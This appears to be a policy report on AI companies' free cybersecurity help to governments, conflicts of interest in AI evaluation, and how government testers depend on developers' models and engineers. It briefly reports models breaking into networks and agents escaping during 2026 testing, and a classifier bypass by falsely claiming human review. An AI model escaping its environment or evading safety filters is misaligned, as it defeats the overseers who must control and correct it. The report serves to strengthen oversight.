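The companies also supplied help that few small localities could have paid for before 2025, even with a free MS-ISAC membership. After attacks on US water systems, OpenAI offered the affected states and utilities up to $1 million in free credits, access and technical help. Their staff used it to review code, develop fixes and check that the fixes worked while the water kept running. Anthropic claims that one state's security team used its products to find more than 40 vulnerabilities in a few hours. These offers fill a gap for small localities, but they build capacity only if local staff can do more than before once the credits run out.

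### Whether the offers make restored funding less likely

The offers could still reduce the chance that federal money returns, even if the companies do not intend that. A member of Congress who opposes Warner's bill could point to $1 billion from OpenAI and argue that taxpayers do not need to pay. State officials who are busy with free tools might lobby less.

There is little sign so far that private help is displacing public capacity. Sen. Mark Warner had introduced the bill by mid-June (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2026). Later that month, a coalition of state and local associations asked the Senate for $300 million to revive the State and Local Cybersecurity Grant Program for a year. Quinlan (2026) reported in *Restoring State and Local Cybersecurity Grant Program tops NASCIO’s congressional priorities* that the association of state chief information officers wrote to congressional leaders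 on 31 August asking them to renew the programme. State officials were evidently still asking for public money after Anthropic's programme began.

However, that letter came three days before OpenAI's announcement, so it cannot show the effect of the larger offer. The lack of a new law is not evidence that the offers caused any delay either, because the grant programme had expired in September 2025 and the House's bill to renew it was already stuck in the Senate.

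The administration's choices have mattered more. In NPR's *Democrats demand Homeland Security officials fund election security ahead of midterms* (2026), two Democrats complained that the administration had not distributed more than $39.6 million that Congress had provided for election security, including the work of MS-ISAC's sister centre. So Congress could fund MS-ISAC without restoring the service. Warner's bill is meant to prevent this by ordering CISA to sign a new agreement with CIS and contact the members that left.

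Some federal support remains. In July 2026 the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) clarified that grant recipients could not pay for memberships that bundle several services but could buy the services separately, according to SC Media's *FEMA clarifies rules for cybersecurity grant funding* (2026). Center for Internet Security's *Federal Cybersecurity Grant Funding Available for MS-ISAC Membership and Services* later announced that grants could pay for membership too. Because the grant programme has expired, this probably helps only recipients with money left from earlier awards. In December, gHale's *Grant Helps Users Prepare for Cyber Events* (2026) reported $7.6 million in continued FEMA funding for a University of Texas San Antonio centre that helps states and localities prepare for attacks.

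The greater risk may come in early 2027. OpenAI's six-month offer ends around the beginning of March, while many states are preparing budgets that start on 1 July. A state with free AI tools might leave MS-ISAC's fee out of its budget and then lose the tools before the budget year begins. The offer would then have displaced public capacity, even though it did not cause the original cut.

The offers could instead strengthen public capacity. If a tool finds 40 vulnerabilities in a few hours, a state's security chief can cite them when asking for more staff. OpenAI's pilot could also make MS-ISAC membership more attractive, because members might get help through the centre that they could not get alone.

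### What credits do not replace

The sums are hard to compare. OpenAI's $1 billion is about 37 times the $27 million that Congress gave MS-ISAC for 2025, but OpenAI will spread it over six months across many kinds of organisations in the United States and abroad. Part of it is OpenAI's own products, which may cost the company less to supply than their price suggests. Anthropic's $15 million would reach 150 governments if each took the $100,000 maximum, whereas MS-ISAC has lost nearly 13,000 members.

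A locality will find credits most useful for finding and fixing flaws in its own systems, and MS-ISAC most useful for learning what attackers are doing elsewhere.

| What a locality needs | What MS-ISAC offers | What AI credits offer |
|---|---|---|
| Finding flaws in its own software | Security assessments, with vulnerability analysis for an extra fee | A model that reviews code and tests fixes |
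| Warning of attacks elsewhere | Alerts based on data that members share | Nothing, unless recipients share what they find |
| Spotting an intruder | Network sensors and a 24-hour operations centre | Help with analysing suspicious activity, if someone collects the data |
| Help during an attack | Incident response and forensic services | A tool for the locality's own responders |
| Proof of protection for an insurer | Membership, which insurers consider | Evidence of fixes, which an insurer may or may not accept |

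Shared warnings become more valuable as more organisations contribute. If a criminal group attacks a school district in Ohio, MS-ISAC can warn a hospital in Oregon. A fall in membership therefore also harms the members who stay, which is why Gilligan admitted when federal funding ended that the centre's output might suffer slightly. By contrast, if 150 governments each use credits on their own systems, each may become safer without learning anything from the others.

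Credits don't supply people either. As Axios reports in *OpenAI launches plan to protect critical infrastructure from AI cyberattacks*, many operators also need more workers who understand the physical systems they are protecting. A model may find a flaw in the software that controls a water pump, but someone who knows the pump must decide whether it is safe to install the fix while the pump is running.

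Trust may be the hardest thing to replace. Local officials were reluctant to tell the federal government about their weaknesses, and the information-sharing centres spent years persuading them to do so. Advocates told Route Fifty that someone would have to rebuild that trust if the centres closed. Localities may also hesitate to describe their weaknesses to a developer, because it wants to sell to them.

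### Government testing when developers hire their own evaluators

The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have promoted independent firms that check their companies' safety practices. Speaking to the Associated Press, Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology nonprofit, asked what role government testing plays if the largest companies test their own models and hire outsiders to do the rest. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice argued that leaving this role unclear weakens independent checks. A developer can limit the access of evaluators it hires or stop using them.

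So far, private evaluators do not seem to have displaced CAISSI, the US federal testing office. The administration has asked Congress to increase the office's budget. The office's worst loss in 2026 was its freedom to publish, which the White House took away, so here, as with MS-ISAC, the government weakened its own capacity first.

A more worrying sign came in September 2026, when President Trump asked leading AI companies to undertake "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact. Two months later, the administration had not explained how it would monitor the companies. If officials treat their tests as a reason not to check, private testing will displace public testing even if CAISSI's budget grows.

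Private help and public capacity can coexist, as they do in car safety. Manufacturers crash-test their own cars, but the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration also runs tests, publishes the data and sets national standards. Buyers can compare cars from rival companies because the agency tests them in the same way. CAISSI could do the same for AI models, and could also run tests that need classified information and check a sample of the private evaluators' work.

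There is also plenty of work that nobody does well yet. Sayash Kapoor, an AI researcher, told the Associated Press that there is no standard process for testing how safely AI agents act in the real world. Earlier methods might check only whether an agent booked the right flight, and miss a serious mistake it made while booking. A public office could develop a better method and let every evaluator use it.

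A government should list the dangers it plans to test for and track which ones it later drops, to tell whether private evaluators are displacing its work. Suppose it stops running a routine cyberattack test because an outside evaluator does it well. The government has reorganised its work if the public testers move on to biological dangers or to checking the evaluator, but it has lost capacity if their jobs disappear.

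### Indicators to track

A public body should start measuring before it accepts an offer, ideally using figures from at least the previous two budget years. The table gives one set of indicators for each way displacement can happen, and two more sets for effects that the state's own staff and budget figures would not show.

| What might happen | Record before the arrangement | Track afterwards | Warning sign |
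|---|---|---|---|
| Budget substitution | Planned spending on testing and response for the next three years | Actual spending, and any mention of the free service in budget papers | Spending falls below the plan, and officials cite the offer |
| Loss of staff | Number of people who can run a test or lead a response, and how many leave each year | Departures, where those people went, and how long their jobs stay empty | Several people leave for the supplier |
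| Loss of skill | Number of tests and drills that staff complete alone, and how long each takes | The same tests and drills, repeated every year without the supplier | Staff take much longer or cannot finish |
| Weaker political pressure | Funding requests and bills in progress | New requests, and what legislators say about the offer | The public body stops asking for money it still needs |
| Worse service overall | Number of hospitals, schools or utilities with protection from any source | The same number, counting both public and private help | Coverage falls while the number of staff or tools rises |
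| Harm to other services | Work that the same specialists do elsewhere | Delays and vacancies in that work | Another office loses the people it needs |

Someone other than the supplier or the official who signed the agreement should collect these figures. A national audit office could do it. Warner's bill contains a simple version of this. It would require CISA to report to Congress how many organisations rejoin MS-ISAC, how many join for the first time and what keeps others out.

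The hardest task is still to work out what would have happened without private help. The developers' programmes offer a good chance to estimate this, because Anthropic admits governments in groups. If more localities apply than it can take, it could choose the first group by lottery and admit the others a year later. Researchers could then compare the two groups, as Deserranno and colleagues compared villages.

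Suppose 100 counties receive credits and 100 wait, and each group starts with an average of 2.0 security staff per county. A year later, the first group averages 1.9 and the second 2.2. The credits have probably displaced about 0.3 staff per county, even though the average in the first group fell by only 0.1. If the waiting counties' average had fallen to 1.5, the credits would have preserved 0.4 staff per county. A difference among only a handful of states could easily be due to chance, but thousands of localities could apply, which would allow a larger comparison.

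A lottery would miss effects in Congress, because a national funding decision affects both groups. To detect those effects, observers should check whether the fiscal year 2027 spending bills fund MS-ISAC, whether the administration then signs an agreement, and whether opponents cite the companies' offers. They should also look at what recipients do when OpenAI's subsidised access ends. A locality has gained some capacity if it can repeat its security checks with its own staff and a different company's model, but much less if it must either pay OpenAI's full price or stop the checks.

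## Finding conflicts of interest when the supplier is also regulated

A government can keep all of its own testers and still get bad advice if the supplier gains from what the government decides. A supplier has a conflict of interest when its other interests could bias its work or give it an unfair advantage, even if nobody has done anything wrong. If a developer tests its own model for a health ministry and reports that the model can't attack hospitals, the report may be accurate, but the ministry has less reason to believe it than if it came from a tester with no financial interest in the result.

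US procurement law sorts these conflicts into three categories: impaired objectivity, biased ground rules and unequal access to information. The law firm Fox Rothschild's *Revolutionary FAR Overhaul* explains that the names come from decisions in contract disputes. The categories are useful in other countries too, because each calls for different remedies.

The rules behind the categories are in Subpart 9.5 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR). In January 2025 the FAR Council proposed moving them to a new subpart 3.12 and adding definitions of the three categories, which Congress had ordered in 2022, but the change has not taken effect. The Department of Commerce (2025), CAISI's parent department, left the new subpart out of its revised Part 3 and promised a later policy. DoD's *Class Deviation* moved Pentagon contracting officers to a revised Part 9 in February 2026. The council's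 formal rewrite of Part 9, proposed in September, made no substantive change to the conflict rules, according to Wiley's *FAR Council Issues Second Round Of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules* (2026). An official should therefore still cite Subpart 9.5, and can use the definitions and examples proposed in 2025 as guidance.

### Impaired objectivity

A supplier's objectivity is impaired when a financial or other interest gives it a reason to be partial. The clearest example is a developer that grades its own model. The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Subpart 9.5* (2026) bars agencies from paying a contractor to evaluate its own or a competitor's offers without proper safeguards. The rule covers competitors' offers since a developer has as much reason to judge a rival's model harshly as to favor its own.

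Some of the examples closely match the situation of regulated parties. In one, an agency that regulates an industry hires a contractor to help build a system for judging licence applications. The contractor should not advise any applicant during the contract or for a reasonable time afterwards. A company that helps a government design its AI tests while advising developers on how to pass them has almost the same conflict. The FAR Council also describes a contractor that helps an agency write policies that may later govern the contractor itself.

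An agency can avoid this kind of conflict by giving the supplier no judgements to make. A developer's engineers could start a test that officials designed, on machines officials control, and let a script score the result, but they should not decide whether their model's answer would help someone grow a dangerous virus. If the work needs judgement, the agency can reduce the risk by giving that part to a company without the conflict, or by asking several suppliers with different interests.

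Sometimes disclosure is enough. Under the 2025 proposal, an agency could accept the remaining risk if it was manageable and the benefit of using the supplier outweighed it. Suppose a developer's engineers advise the ministry on which software gets the best performance from their model. They might prefer the model to look weak, but the ministry can try other software and see whether the score rises.

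### Biased ground rules

Ground rules are biased when a supplier, while working on one government contract, influences the requirements or selection criteria for another that it could win. Suppose a ministry asks a developer to help specify a tool for finding flaws in hospital software, and the developer recommends requiring a feature that only its own model has. The recommendation may be sincere, but adopting it would exclude every other supplier.

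The usual remedy is to keep the supplier out of the later competition; disclosure alone is not enough. The regulation makes exceptions when several contractors helped prepare the description of the work, or when companies acted as industry representatives under close government supervision. The council's proposal would forbid contracting officers from accepting any risk of unfair competitive advantage, although the head of an agency could waive the rule in writing.

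The legal category of biased ground rules covers only competition for contracts, but a regulated party may care more about the rules it must follow. Suppose an office plans to require extra safeguards for any model that succeeds in 30% of attacks on a mock hospital. A developer whose next model succeeds in 35% advises setting the threshold at 40%. Because no contract is at stake, US law would treat this as impaired objectivity. The remedy is still similar to the one for biased ground rules. Officials should hear the developer's arguments, then set the threshold without the developer present.

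### Unequal access to information

A supplier has unequal access when the government gives it information that its competitors lack and that could help it win a contract. The natural advantage of having done similar work before is fair and doesn't count as unequal access. An agency can often fix the problem by giving all bidders the same information, or by requiring a firewall between the people who have it and those preparing the bid. The council's proposal treats disqualification as a last resort.

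AI testing needs a stricter approach. If one developer learns the questions in a secret biological weapons test, sending them to every other developer would make the competition fair but ruin the test, because all the developers could train their models on them. The office has to withhold the questions from all developers, or replace them after a leak. A firewall can stop a testing company's staff from sharing files with a developer that owns part of the company, but it does nothing about bias, because the staff still know who the owner is.

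### The EU and UK rules, and the help they miss

The EU's 2014 procurement directive, which applies to national authorities, has separate rules for conflicts of interest among the buyer's staff and for companies that helped prepare a contract. Before excluding such a company, an authority must try to restore fair competition, for example by telling other bidders what the company learned. The EU's AI Act is stricter about testing. It requires that outside experts appointed by the European Commission to evaluate a general-purpose model be independent of any AI provider.

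Britain's Procurement Act 2023 requires public bodies to look for conflicts of interest throughout a purchase and prepare a written assessment of them. If a conflict gives a supplier an unfair advantage that nobody can remove, the authority must exclude that supplier. The assessment covers consultants and others who can influence the purchase, so it would include a developer's engineer who helps a ministry choose an AI tool.

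A low bid can be a sign of a conflict of interest. In 2020 the European Commission hired BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager, to study how to build environmental and social goals into banking rules, which could affect the large investments BlackRock manages. BlackRock bid €280,000, about half the maximum budget. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU bodies, concluded that the Commission should have checked more rigorously for conflicts, and suggested that a company might bid low to gain insight and influence. The Ombudsman did not find maladministration, partly because the EU's rules on conflicts of interest were too weak.

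Free testing may fall outside these rules entirely. The EU and UK laws mainly cover contracts in which the supplier receives something of value. The US proposal would exempt purchases below a few hundred thousand dollars, including an order for ChatGPT at $1. A public body should therefore apply the three categories to any outside help that could influence its decisions, whatever the price.

### The Pentagon's agreements with four developers

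In September 2026, The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* described more than 400 pages of records the outlet obtained through a lawsuit about the Defense Department's 2025 agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. Each agreement was worth up to $200 million. The companies agreed to build AI prototypes and to advise the department buying them. The table applies the three categories to the advisory terms.

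| Term of the agreements | Main conflict | How it could cause harm |
|---|---|---|
| Companies forecast the risks of their coming models | Impaired objectivity | A company plays down a danger that could cost it sales, or plays up one that its products address |
| Companies comment on the department's strategy for adopting AI | Biased ground rules | The strategy favours the kind of AI they sell |
| Companies may receive briefings on missions, threats and future AI plans | Unequal access | Their rivals learn later what the department wants to buy |
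| Companies may receive benchmark datasets for military tasks | Unequal access | Their models train on the questions and score better than they should |

Subpart 9.5 probably does not apply to these agreements. The Pentagon announced its agreement with OpenAI as an "other transaction", a flexible form for prototypes that falls outside the FAR, and the others appear to take the same form. If so, the department would have had to write its own conflict rules into the agreements.

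According to the contracts, the developers have "advanced risk forecasting tradecraft" and a clear view of the next wave of models, so their forecasts could help the department avoid strategic surprise. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, told The Intercept that this claim is dubious. She argued that the developers' forecasts so far have offered little evidence and have stressed risks that serve the developers' interests, such as an AI arms race and speculative threats to human existence. She also pointed out that models from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into other companies' networks during testing, which makes her doubt that the two developers should help design safeguards. She considers it a conflict of interest and a "subversion of democratic processes" to let developers judge the risks of their own products, and she wants the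 government to rely on independent assessments.

The best reply is that a developer knows more about its unreleased models than anyone outside it. An independent evaluator can test a model that exists, but the Pentagon also needs to know what might arrive in a year. Under the agreements, the developers give advice, which officials can reject. Officials can also compare advice from four rivals, and the FAR Council recommends consulting more than one contractor to allow such comparisons. The break-ins support Khlaaf's doubts about competence, but they also suggest that some of the developers' warnings about losing control of AI were not so speculative.

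Comparing rivals is less useful, however, when their interests align. If OpenAI exaggerates the strength of its next model, Google has a reason to correct the claim. But all four companies gain if the Pentagon concludes that it must buy more advanced AI quickly, so none of them has much reason to challenge that conclusion. The department needs at least one adviser who would lose nothing if it bought less.

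Khlaaf's objection therefore applies more to relying on the forecasts than to asking for them. The Pentagon could ask for predictions that it can check later. For example, a developer might estimate a 60% chance that its next model will complete a certain 32-step network attack in at least half of its attempts. Government testers would write down their own estimate first, then run the attack when the model arrived. After a dozen such predictions, officials would have some idea of which companies tended to understate their models' dangers.

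Outsiders can't tell whether the Pentagon does anything like this. Later versions of the contracts added new deliverables, but the government redacted their descriptions. A February 2026 amendment lets OpenAI place its engineers inside military units to help staff use its system, but the government redacted the amendment's entire section on oversight. OpenAI told The Intercept that its agreement bars uses such as mass domestic surveillance. That statement addresses how the military uses the models but doesn't explain how the military checks the company's advice. The Intercept is suing OpenAI over copyright and discloses the suit in the article.

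### Scale's chemistry benchmark and Meta's stake

Scale AI's work for CAISSI shows how a supplier's ownership can create a conflict of interest even when its conduct does not. In October 2026 Scale released DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that Scale ran it on about 30 advanced models. The models typically answered about half the questions correctly, and the best answered about 67% correctly. They usually answered even when they recognised that a question might be dangerous.

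The government chose chemistry as the subject, which kept an important decision in public hands, and Scale wants officials to draw the conclusions. But Scale wrote and ran the test, and Meta, which develops its own AI models, owns 49% of Scale. Scale's founder, Alexandr Wang, left to lead Meta's AI work but kept a seat on Scale's board.

These ties could lead Scale to grade Meta's models generously or word questions to favor them. If the secret questions reached Meta, it could train its models on them. Scale also hopes to build similar tests in other fields, so the method it developed with CAISSI could become the standard by which agencies judge Scale's competitors. There is no evidence that any of this has happened.

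A rule based on corporate control could miss this conflict of interest. US procurement rules treat two companies as affiliates when one can control the other, and Meta's stake in Scale reportedly carries no votes. Even so, Reuters reported in June 2025 that Google, then Scale's largest customer, planned to leave because it feared exposing its plans to a rival. Subpart 9.5 would also not apply automatically, because Scale and CAISI work under a cooperative research agreement, not a procurement contract.

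CAISSI can reduce the risk and still use the benchmark. It could keep 200 of the questions and have its own staff run them on Meta's models and a few others. If Meta's models scored 60% on Scale's 400 questions and 45% on CAISSI's 200, while the other models scored about the same on both, officials would have good reason to look for a leak or biased grading. CAISSI would need to divide the questions at random so that neither set was harder.

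### Industry money for public evaluators

Developers can also fund the public body itself. The Institute for Progress supports the EPIC Act, a bill that would create a nonprofit NIST Foundation to let companies and philanthropies fund parts of NIST, including CAISI. The money could pay for fellowships and large partnerships that are poorly suited to normal federal funding. The institute expects Congress to keep paying for the core work.

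The risk is that core and additional work are hard to separate. Suppose a foundation funds ten fellows, half of them with money from one developer, and the fellows become CAISSI's best biology testers. If that developer withdrew its money after a bad result, CAISSI would lose five of them. CAISSI's managers would know this even if the developer never threatened to withdraw.

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) used a similar foundation to fund a $100 million trial of moderate drinking, with most of the money promised by brewers and distillers. NIH cancelled the trial in June 2018. Its investigation found that staff had courted the industry before the trial began and appeared to have framed the science to favour finding a health benefit. Reviewers also worried that the design could detect benefits while missing harms such as cancer. Sending the money through a foundation did not prevent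 the bias, because officials had shaped the project to attract donors.

UK AISI already runs a research fund partly financed by industry. The Alignment Project, launched in July 2025, pays outside researchers to study how to keep advanced AI systems under control. Anthropic and Amazon Web Services were among the first backers. In February 2026 the British government announced that OpenAI was adding £5.6 million, about a fifth of a fund that then stood at £27 million. OpenAI said its grant would not influence the choice of projects.

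This is a much weaker conflict than a developer paying for tests of its own models, because the money goes to outside research and several funders share the cost. Still, researchers who hope for another grant may avoid projects that would embarrass a donor. A public evaluator could reduce this risk by publishing each donor's share, refusing money tied to a particular test and keeping donors off selection panels. It should also be able to pay for every test of a donor's models with public money alone.

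### Hiring people from developers

Collin Burns, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, was removed as CAISI's director after four days. Accounts of what happened differ. His removal raises the question of when a job at a developer should disqualify someone.

Transformer attributed Burns's removal partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a *Washington Post* report that the White House acted after realising Burns had worked for Anthropic. The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department was still bringing Burns on board when it chose Chris Fall instead. An official said only that the department had decided to move in a different direction.

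If the *Post*'s account is right, the White House disqualified him just for having worked for a particular employer. US ethics law is more precise. Federal employees commit a crime if they work on a matter that affects their own financial interests, so a director with Anthropic shares would have to sell them, get a waiver or stay away from such matters. Separate rules generally keep new employees away from matters involving a former employer for a year, unless their agency permits it. These rules remove the current conflict while letting the government use the person's skill. CAISI also employs Paul Christiano, who used to work at OpenAI, so the government has not disqualified everyone who has worked for a developer.

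Officials could reasonably hold a director to a higher standard than a tester. If a tester can't work on Anthropic's models for a year, a colleague can take over. A director with the same restriction would have to stay out of some of the office's most important decisions, and rival developers might doubt the decisions the director still made. These concerns are a reason to check how much of the job a candidate could do, but they don't justify rejecting someone because officials are feuding with that person's former employer.

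Public bodies also need developer experience for fewer jobs than they might think. Universities, nonprofits and other government laboratories can supply biologists, statisticians and many cybersecurity experts, but few people outside the developers have experience of training the most advanced models. That experience helps most when officials must judge whether a company's explanation of a strange result is plausible, or get the best performance from an unfamiliar model. A testing team of eight might need only two people with it, ideally from different companies.

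A tester's next job can create a bigger conflict of interest than their last one. The president's science adviser wants short "tours of duty", which mean that many testers will expect to return to industry. A tester who hopes to join Google next year has a reason to go easy on Google now, and no list of past employers would reveal it. The office can require staff to report job talks immediately, and then take them off that company's models. It could also ban former staff from dealing with the office on their new employer's behalf for a year or two. A complete ban on returning to industry would be safer, but few people with these skills would accept a government job on those terms.

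Staff seconded by a developer that continues to pay them need the tightest limits, because their careers still depend on the company. They can teach officials how a model works, but they should not score tests, read other companies' results or draft conclusions.

### How PwC Australia's leak came to light

The case of PwC Australia, part of a global accounting and consulting firm, shows what can happen when a government takes advice from a company whose clients must obey the resulting rules. The Australian Treasury consulted Peter Collins, a PwC tax partner, on new laws against tax avoidance by multinational companies. He signed confidentiality agreements, then shared the government's plans with colleagues. PwC used the plans to sell multinationals ways around a new law before it took effect. The first fees came to about A$2.5 million, according to an internal email. The tax office later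 estimated that blocking the schemes had protected about A$180 million in tax a year.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| January 2016 | The new law takes effect, and the tax office soon notices companies restructuring to escape it |
| 2016 onwards | The tax office uses its legal powers to demand PwC's documents |
| July 2020 | The tax office refers the matter to the Tax Practitioners Board, which regulates tax advisers |
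| Late 2022 | The board bars Collins from practising as a tax agent for two years and orders PwC to train staff on conflicts |
| January 2023 | The *Australian Financial Review* reveals the case |
| May 2023 | A Senate committee publishes 144 pages of emails, PwC's chief executive resigns and the Treasury calls in the federal police |
| Mid-2023 | PwC agrees to sell its government consulting business for A$1 |

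The conflict combined impaired objectivity with unequal access. PwC's clients wanted a weak law, and its adviser knew the details before other tax firms did. The Treasury could have reduced the first risk by hearing from advisers with no multinational clients. It could have reduced the second by telling PwC less, or by barring PwC from selling advice on the law for a fixed period after it took effect.

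The Treasury relied on signed agreements, which did not reveal the breach. Another agency found it after noticing that companies had adapted to the law suspiciously fast. Tax secrecy law then limited what that agency could tell the Treasury, and the breach became public seven years after the first signs. The government has since made it easier for agencies to share such information and raised the maximum penalty for promoting tax avoidance schemes from A$7.8 million to more than A$780 million.

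An AI testing office can look for the same kind of sign. If it shares part of a test with a developer, it should keep a matching part secret and compare the scores. If a model refuses 90% of the dangerous requests its developer has seen but 60% of equally dangerous new ones, the developer has probably trained it on the shared requests, deliberately or not. The office can also give each company a slightly different version of a confidential document, so that a leaked copy shows where it came from. It should agree in advance which other agencies it will tell about a suspected breach, and check that the law allows it to do so.

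### A disclosure checklist

The FAR Council's 2025 proposal would have required bidders to disclose relevant interests, confirm that the disclosure was complete, explain how they would deal with any conflict and report changes. The checklist below adapts these requirements to AI evaluation and incident response. A senior person at the supplier should sign it before work begins, even if the work is free. Officials who choose or supervise the supplier should also answer the question about people.

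| What to disclose | What the public body can do about it |
|---|---|
| Income over the past three years from any developer whose models the work covers | Give those models to another evaluator, or repeat a sample of the tests |
| Any developer's stake in the supplier, with or without votes, and any shared directors | Keep secret tests away from the supplier, or have public staff score that developer's models |
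| Rules, investigations or licensing decisions that could affect the supplier, and its lobbying on them | Keep the supplier out of thresholds, conclusions and enforcement |
| Contracts the supplier hopes to win that the work could influence | Bar it from those contracts for a fixed period, or take the advice from someone else |
| Requirements, standards or tests that the supplier has already helped to write | Have someone without a stake review them |
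| Confidential government information that the supplier holds or would receive, and who could see it | Withhold what it does not need, ban its use in training models and log who opens it |
| Past employers, shares, current job talks and outside pay of everyone doing the work | Require them to sell shares, or move them to another company's models |
| Free services, credits and donations to the public body, including those paid through a foundation | Publish them, and plan how the work would continue if they stopped |
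| Existing firewalls, professional standards and limits on future contracts | Check that they work before relying on them |
| Any change to these answers, within five working days | Pause the affected work until an official has reviewed it |

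## Running government tests with the developer's access, tools and staff

An office can learn where a developer's interests lie from a signed disclosure form, but it still needs that developer's model, and often its software, machines and engineers. A government evaluation has seven steps: agree on the scope, obtain the model, set up a secure environment, draw out the model's full abilities, grade the results, interpret them and report. The developer can influence every step, sometimes unintentionally.

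### From scope to report

Officials usually see the developer's own risk assessment before they settle the scope. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the company gave testers at both bodies the design of its safeguards, a record of known weaknesses and the specific requests its models should refuse. Anthropic found that this helped them focus on the most valuable areas. But testers may then spend their time on dangers the developer already knows about. To guard against this, an office can write its own list of dangers before it opens the developer's files, and keep one or two testers from seeing those files. If these testers find problems that the others miss, the files had narrowed the others' search.

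Next the office needs the model, ideally in several versions. Anthropic supplied versions ranging from unprotected to fully protected, so testers could measure how much the safeguards reduced the danger. But a developer may keep training the model after handing it over, so the public may get a more capable model than the one officials tested. The developer should state in writing which version it supplied and what it changed afterwards. Officials can then run 50 difficult but harmless tasks on the supplied and released versions. If the released model completes 35 and the earlier one completed 20, the earlier test results no longer apply to the released model.

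Government tests often run on the developer's own machines, where the developer can record all the questions and could train its next model on them. The best protection is to run the model on government machines. If that is impossible, the developer can stop recording the testers' work. But those records also help catch an agent that escapes, as models from OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2026. A government office that asks the developer to turn off its logs must therefore keep its own, restrict the agent's network access and have someone on duty who can stop the run.

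Officials depend most on the developer's engineers for elicitation, which means drawing out the model's full abilities. Suppose an agent completes 20% of attacks on a mock hospital with the developer's software. The office should also try at least one set-up of its own, and keep giving the agent more time until extra time stops helping. If the success rate then reaches 45%, the first figure reflected the limits of the tools more than those of the model. UK AISI publishes free testing software called Inspect, which other governments can build on without relying on a developer. The developer should also disclose its best score on similar tasks, because an office that cannot match that score needs to improve its elicitation.

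Generous help can also distort a test, by making safeguards look weaker than they are. Anthropic gave government testers live scores from its classifiers, the filters that look for dangerous requests and answers. The testers could use the scores to refine each attack. They found, for example, that falsely claiming a human had reviewed the material could get past the filter entirely. A criminal would not see the scores and would probably take longer to find the same trick. Officials should therefore report how long an attack takes with and without the scores.

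A script can grade some tests, but for others the developer may supply an AI grader or written rules on what counts as dangerous. The developer wrote those rules to decide what its product should refuse, so they may leave out risks that worry a health ministry. Officials should write their own scoring rules, hide from graders which model produced each answer, and grade the steps the agent took as well as the outcome. They should also keep the questions secret. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reports that NIST's own programme, the AI Technology Evaluation, grades models on exclusive data.

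The developer will often have an explanation for a bad result, such as a faulty task or a flaw it has since fixed, and it may well be right. The office should write down its own conclusion before asking for that explanation, then record every change it makes in response to the developer's comments. It should also test any claimed fix against variations of the original attack. Government testers once disguised harmful requests in a way that defeated Anthropic's detection across many subjects. Anthropic decided that blocking this one method was not enough and rebuilt the underlying safeguards.

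A developer may ask for deletions from the final report to protect its trade secrets. Officials should decide on each deletion themselves and give a reason for it. They should at least publish which model they tested, for how long, with what access and on whose machines. Readers could then tell a thorough test that found nothing from a hurried one.

### Re-grading a sample

Suppose a developer runs a large test for the government and grades all 10,000 results itself. Officials do not have time to grade them again, but they can check 60 chosen at random. If 5% of the developer's grades are wrong, each result they pick has a 95% chance of having the right grade. The chance that all 60 grades are right is:

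0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.046

The chance of finding at least one error is therefore 1 − 0.046 = 0.954, or about 95%. The table shows this chance for other patterns of error. In its last row, the 10,000 results come from 500 tasks with 20 runs each, and a faulty scoring rule has spoiled all 20 runs of each of 25 tasks.

| Wrong grades | What officials re-grade | Chance of finding at least one error |
|---|---|---|
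| 5%, spread evenly | 60 random results | 95% |
| 1%, spread evenly | 60 random results | 45% |
| 1%, spread evenly | 300 random results | 95% |
| 5%, all in 25 of the 500 tasks | All 20 runs of 3 random tasks | 14% |

The last check also covers 60 results, but officials made only three random choices to select them. They may choose this method because a reviewer has to learn each task before grading it. Checking 60 results picked separately would still find an error about 95% of the time.

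Errors can also concentrate in the field that matters most. Suppose 200 of the 10,000 results concern biological weapons, and half of those grades are wrong while the rest of the 10,000 are right. The overall error rate is only 1%, so a random check of 60 results will probably find no errors, and there is a 30% chance that it will include no biology results. Officials should sample each danger separately, since checking 60 biology results would almost certainly reveal the problem.

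A small error rate can matter if the errors are all in the same direction. If a developer reports that its model succeeded in 28% of attacks, but another 5% of all attacks were successes wrongly marked as failures, the true rate is 33%, which would exceed a threshold of 30%.

Re-grading cannot fix a weak test, because if an agent failed for lack of good tools, the developer was still correct to grade the run as a failure. A developer could also leave out runs it would prefer officials not to see. Officials should therefore choose the sample from a list of runs they recorded themselves, and repeat some runs from the beginning.

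### The US agreements

The US federal testing office gets its access through voluntary agreements. Anthropic and OpenAI made the first ones in 2024. On 5 May 2026 the office, then called CAISI, announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. That brought the total to five developers, since the two earlier agreements continue on updated terms, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*.

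NIST announced that CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased advanced models. The agreements cover tests before and after release and allow work in classified settings. Experts from other agencies can take part, so a weapons specialist with classified knowledge can help judge an answer that a computer scientist could not.

The number of evaluations shows that developers cooperate regularly, but not how long each test lasted or whether a developer changed anything as a result. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the original agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about the tests.

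### Executive Order 14409

President Trump's order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), created a second route, with the security agencies in charge. Under Section 3, the director of the NSA, after consulting other officials, uses the new classified cyber tests to decide which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models".

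The developer of a covered model may give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". These organisations, which the developer and the government choose together, get early access partly to strengthen the security of essential services. If they receive the model before the public does, officials may have more than 30 days before the general release.

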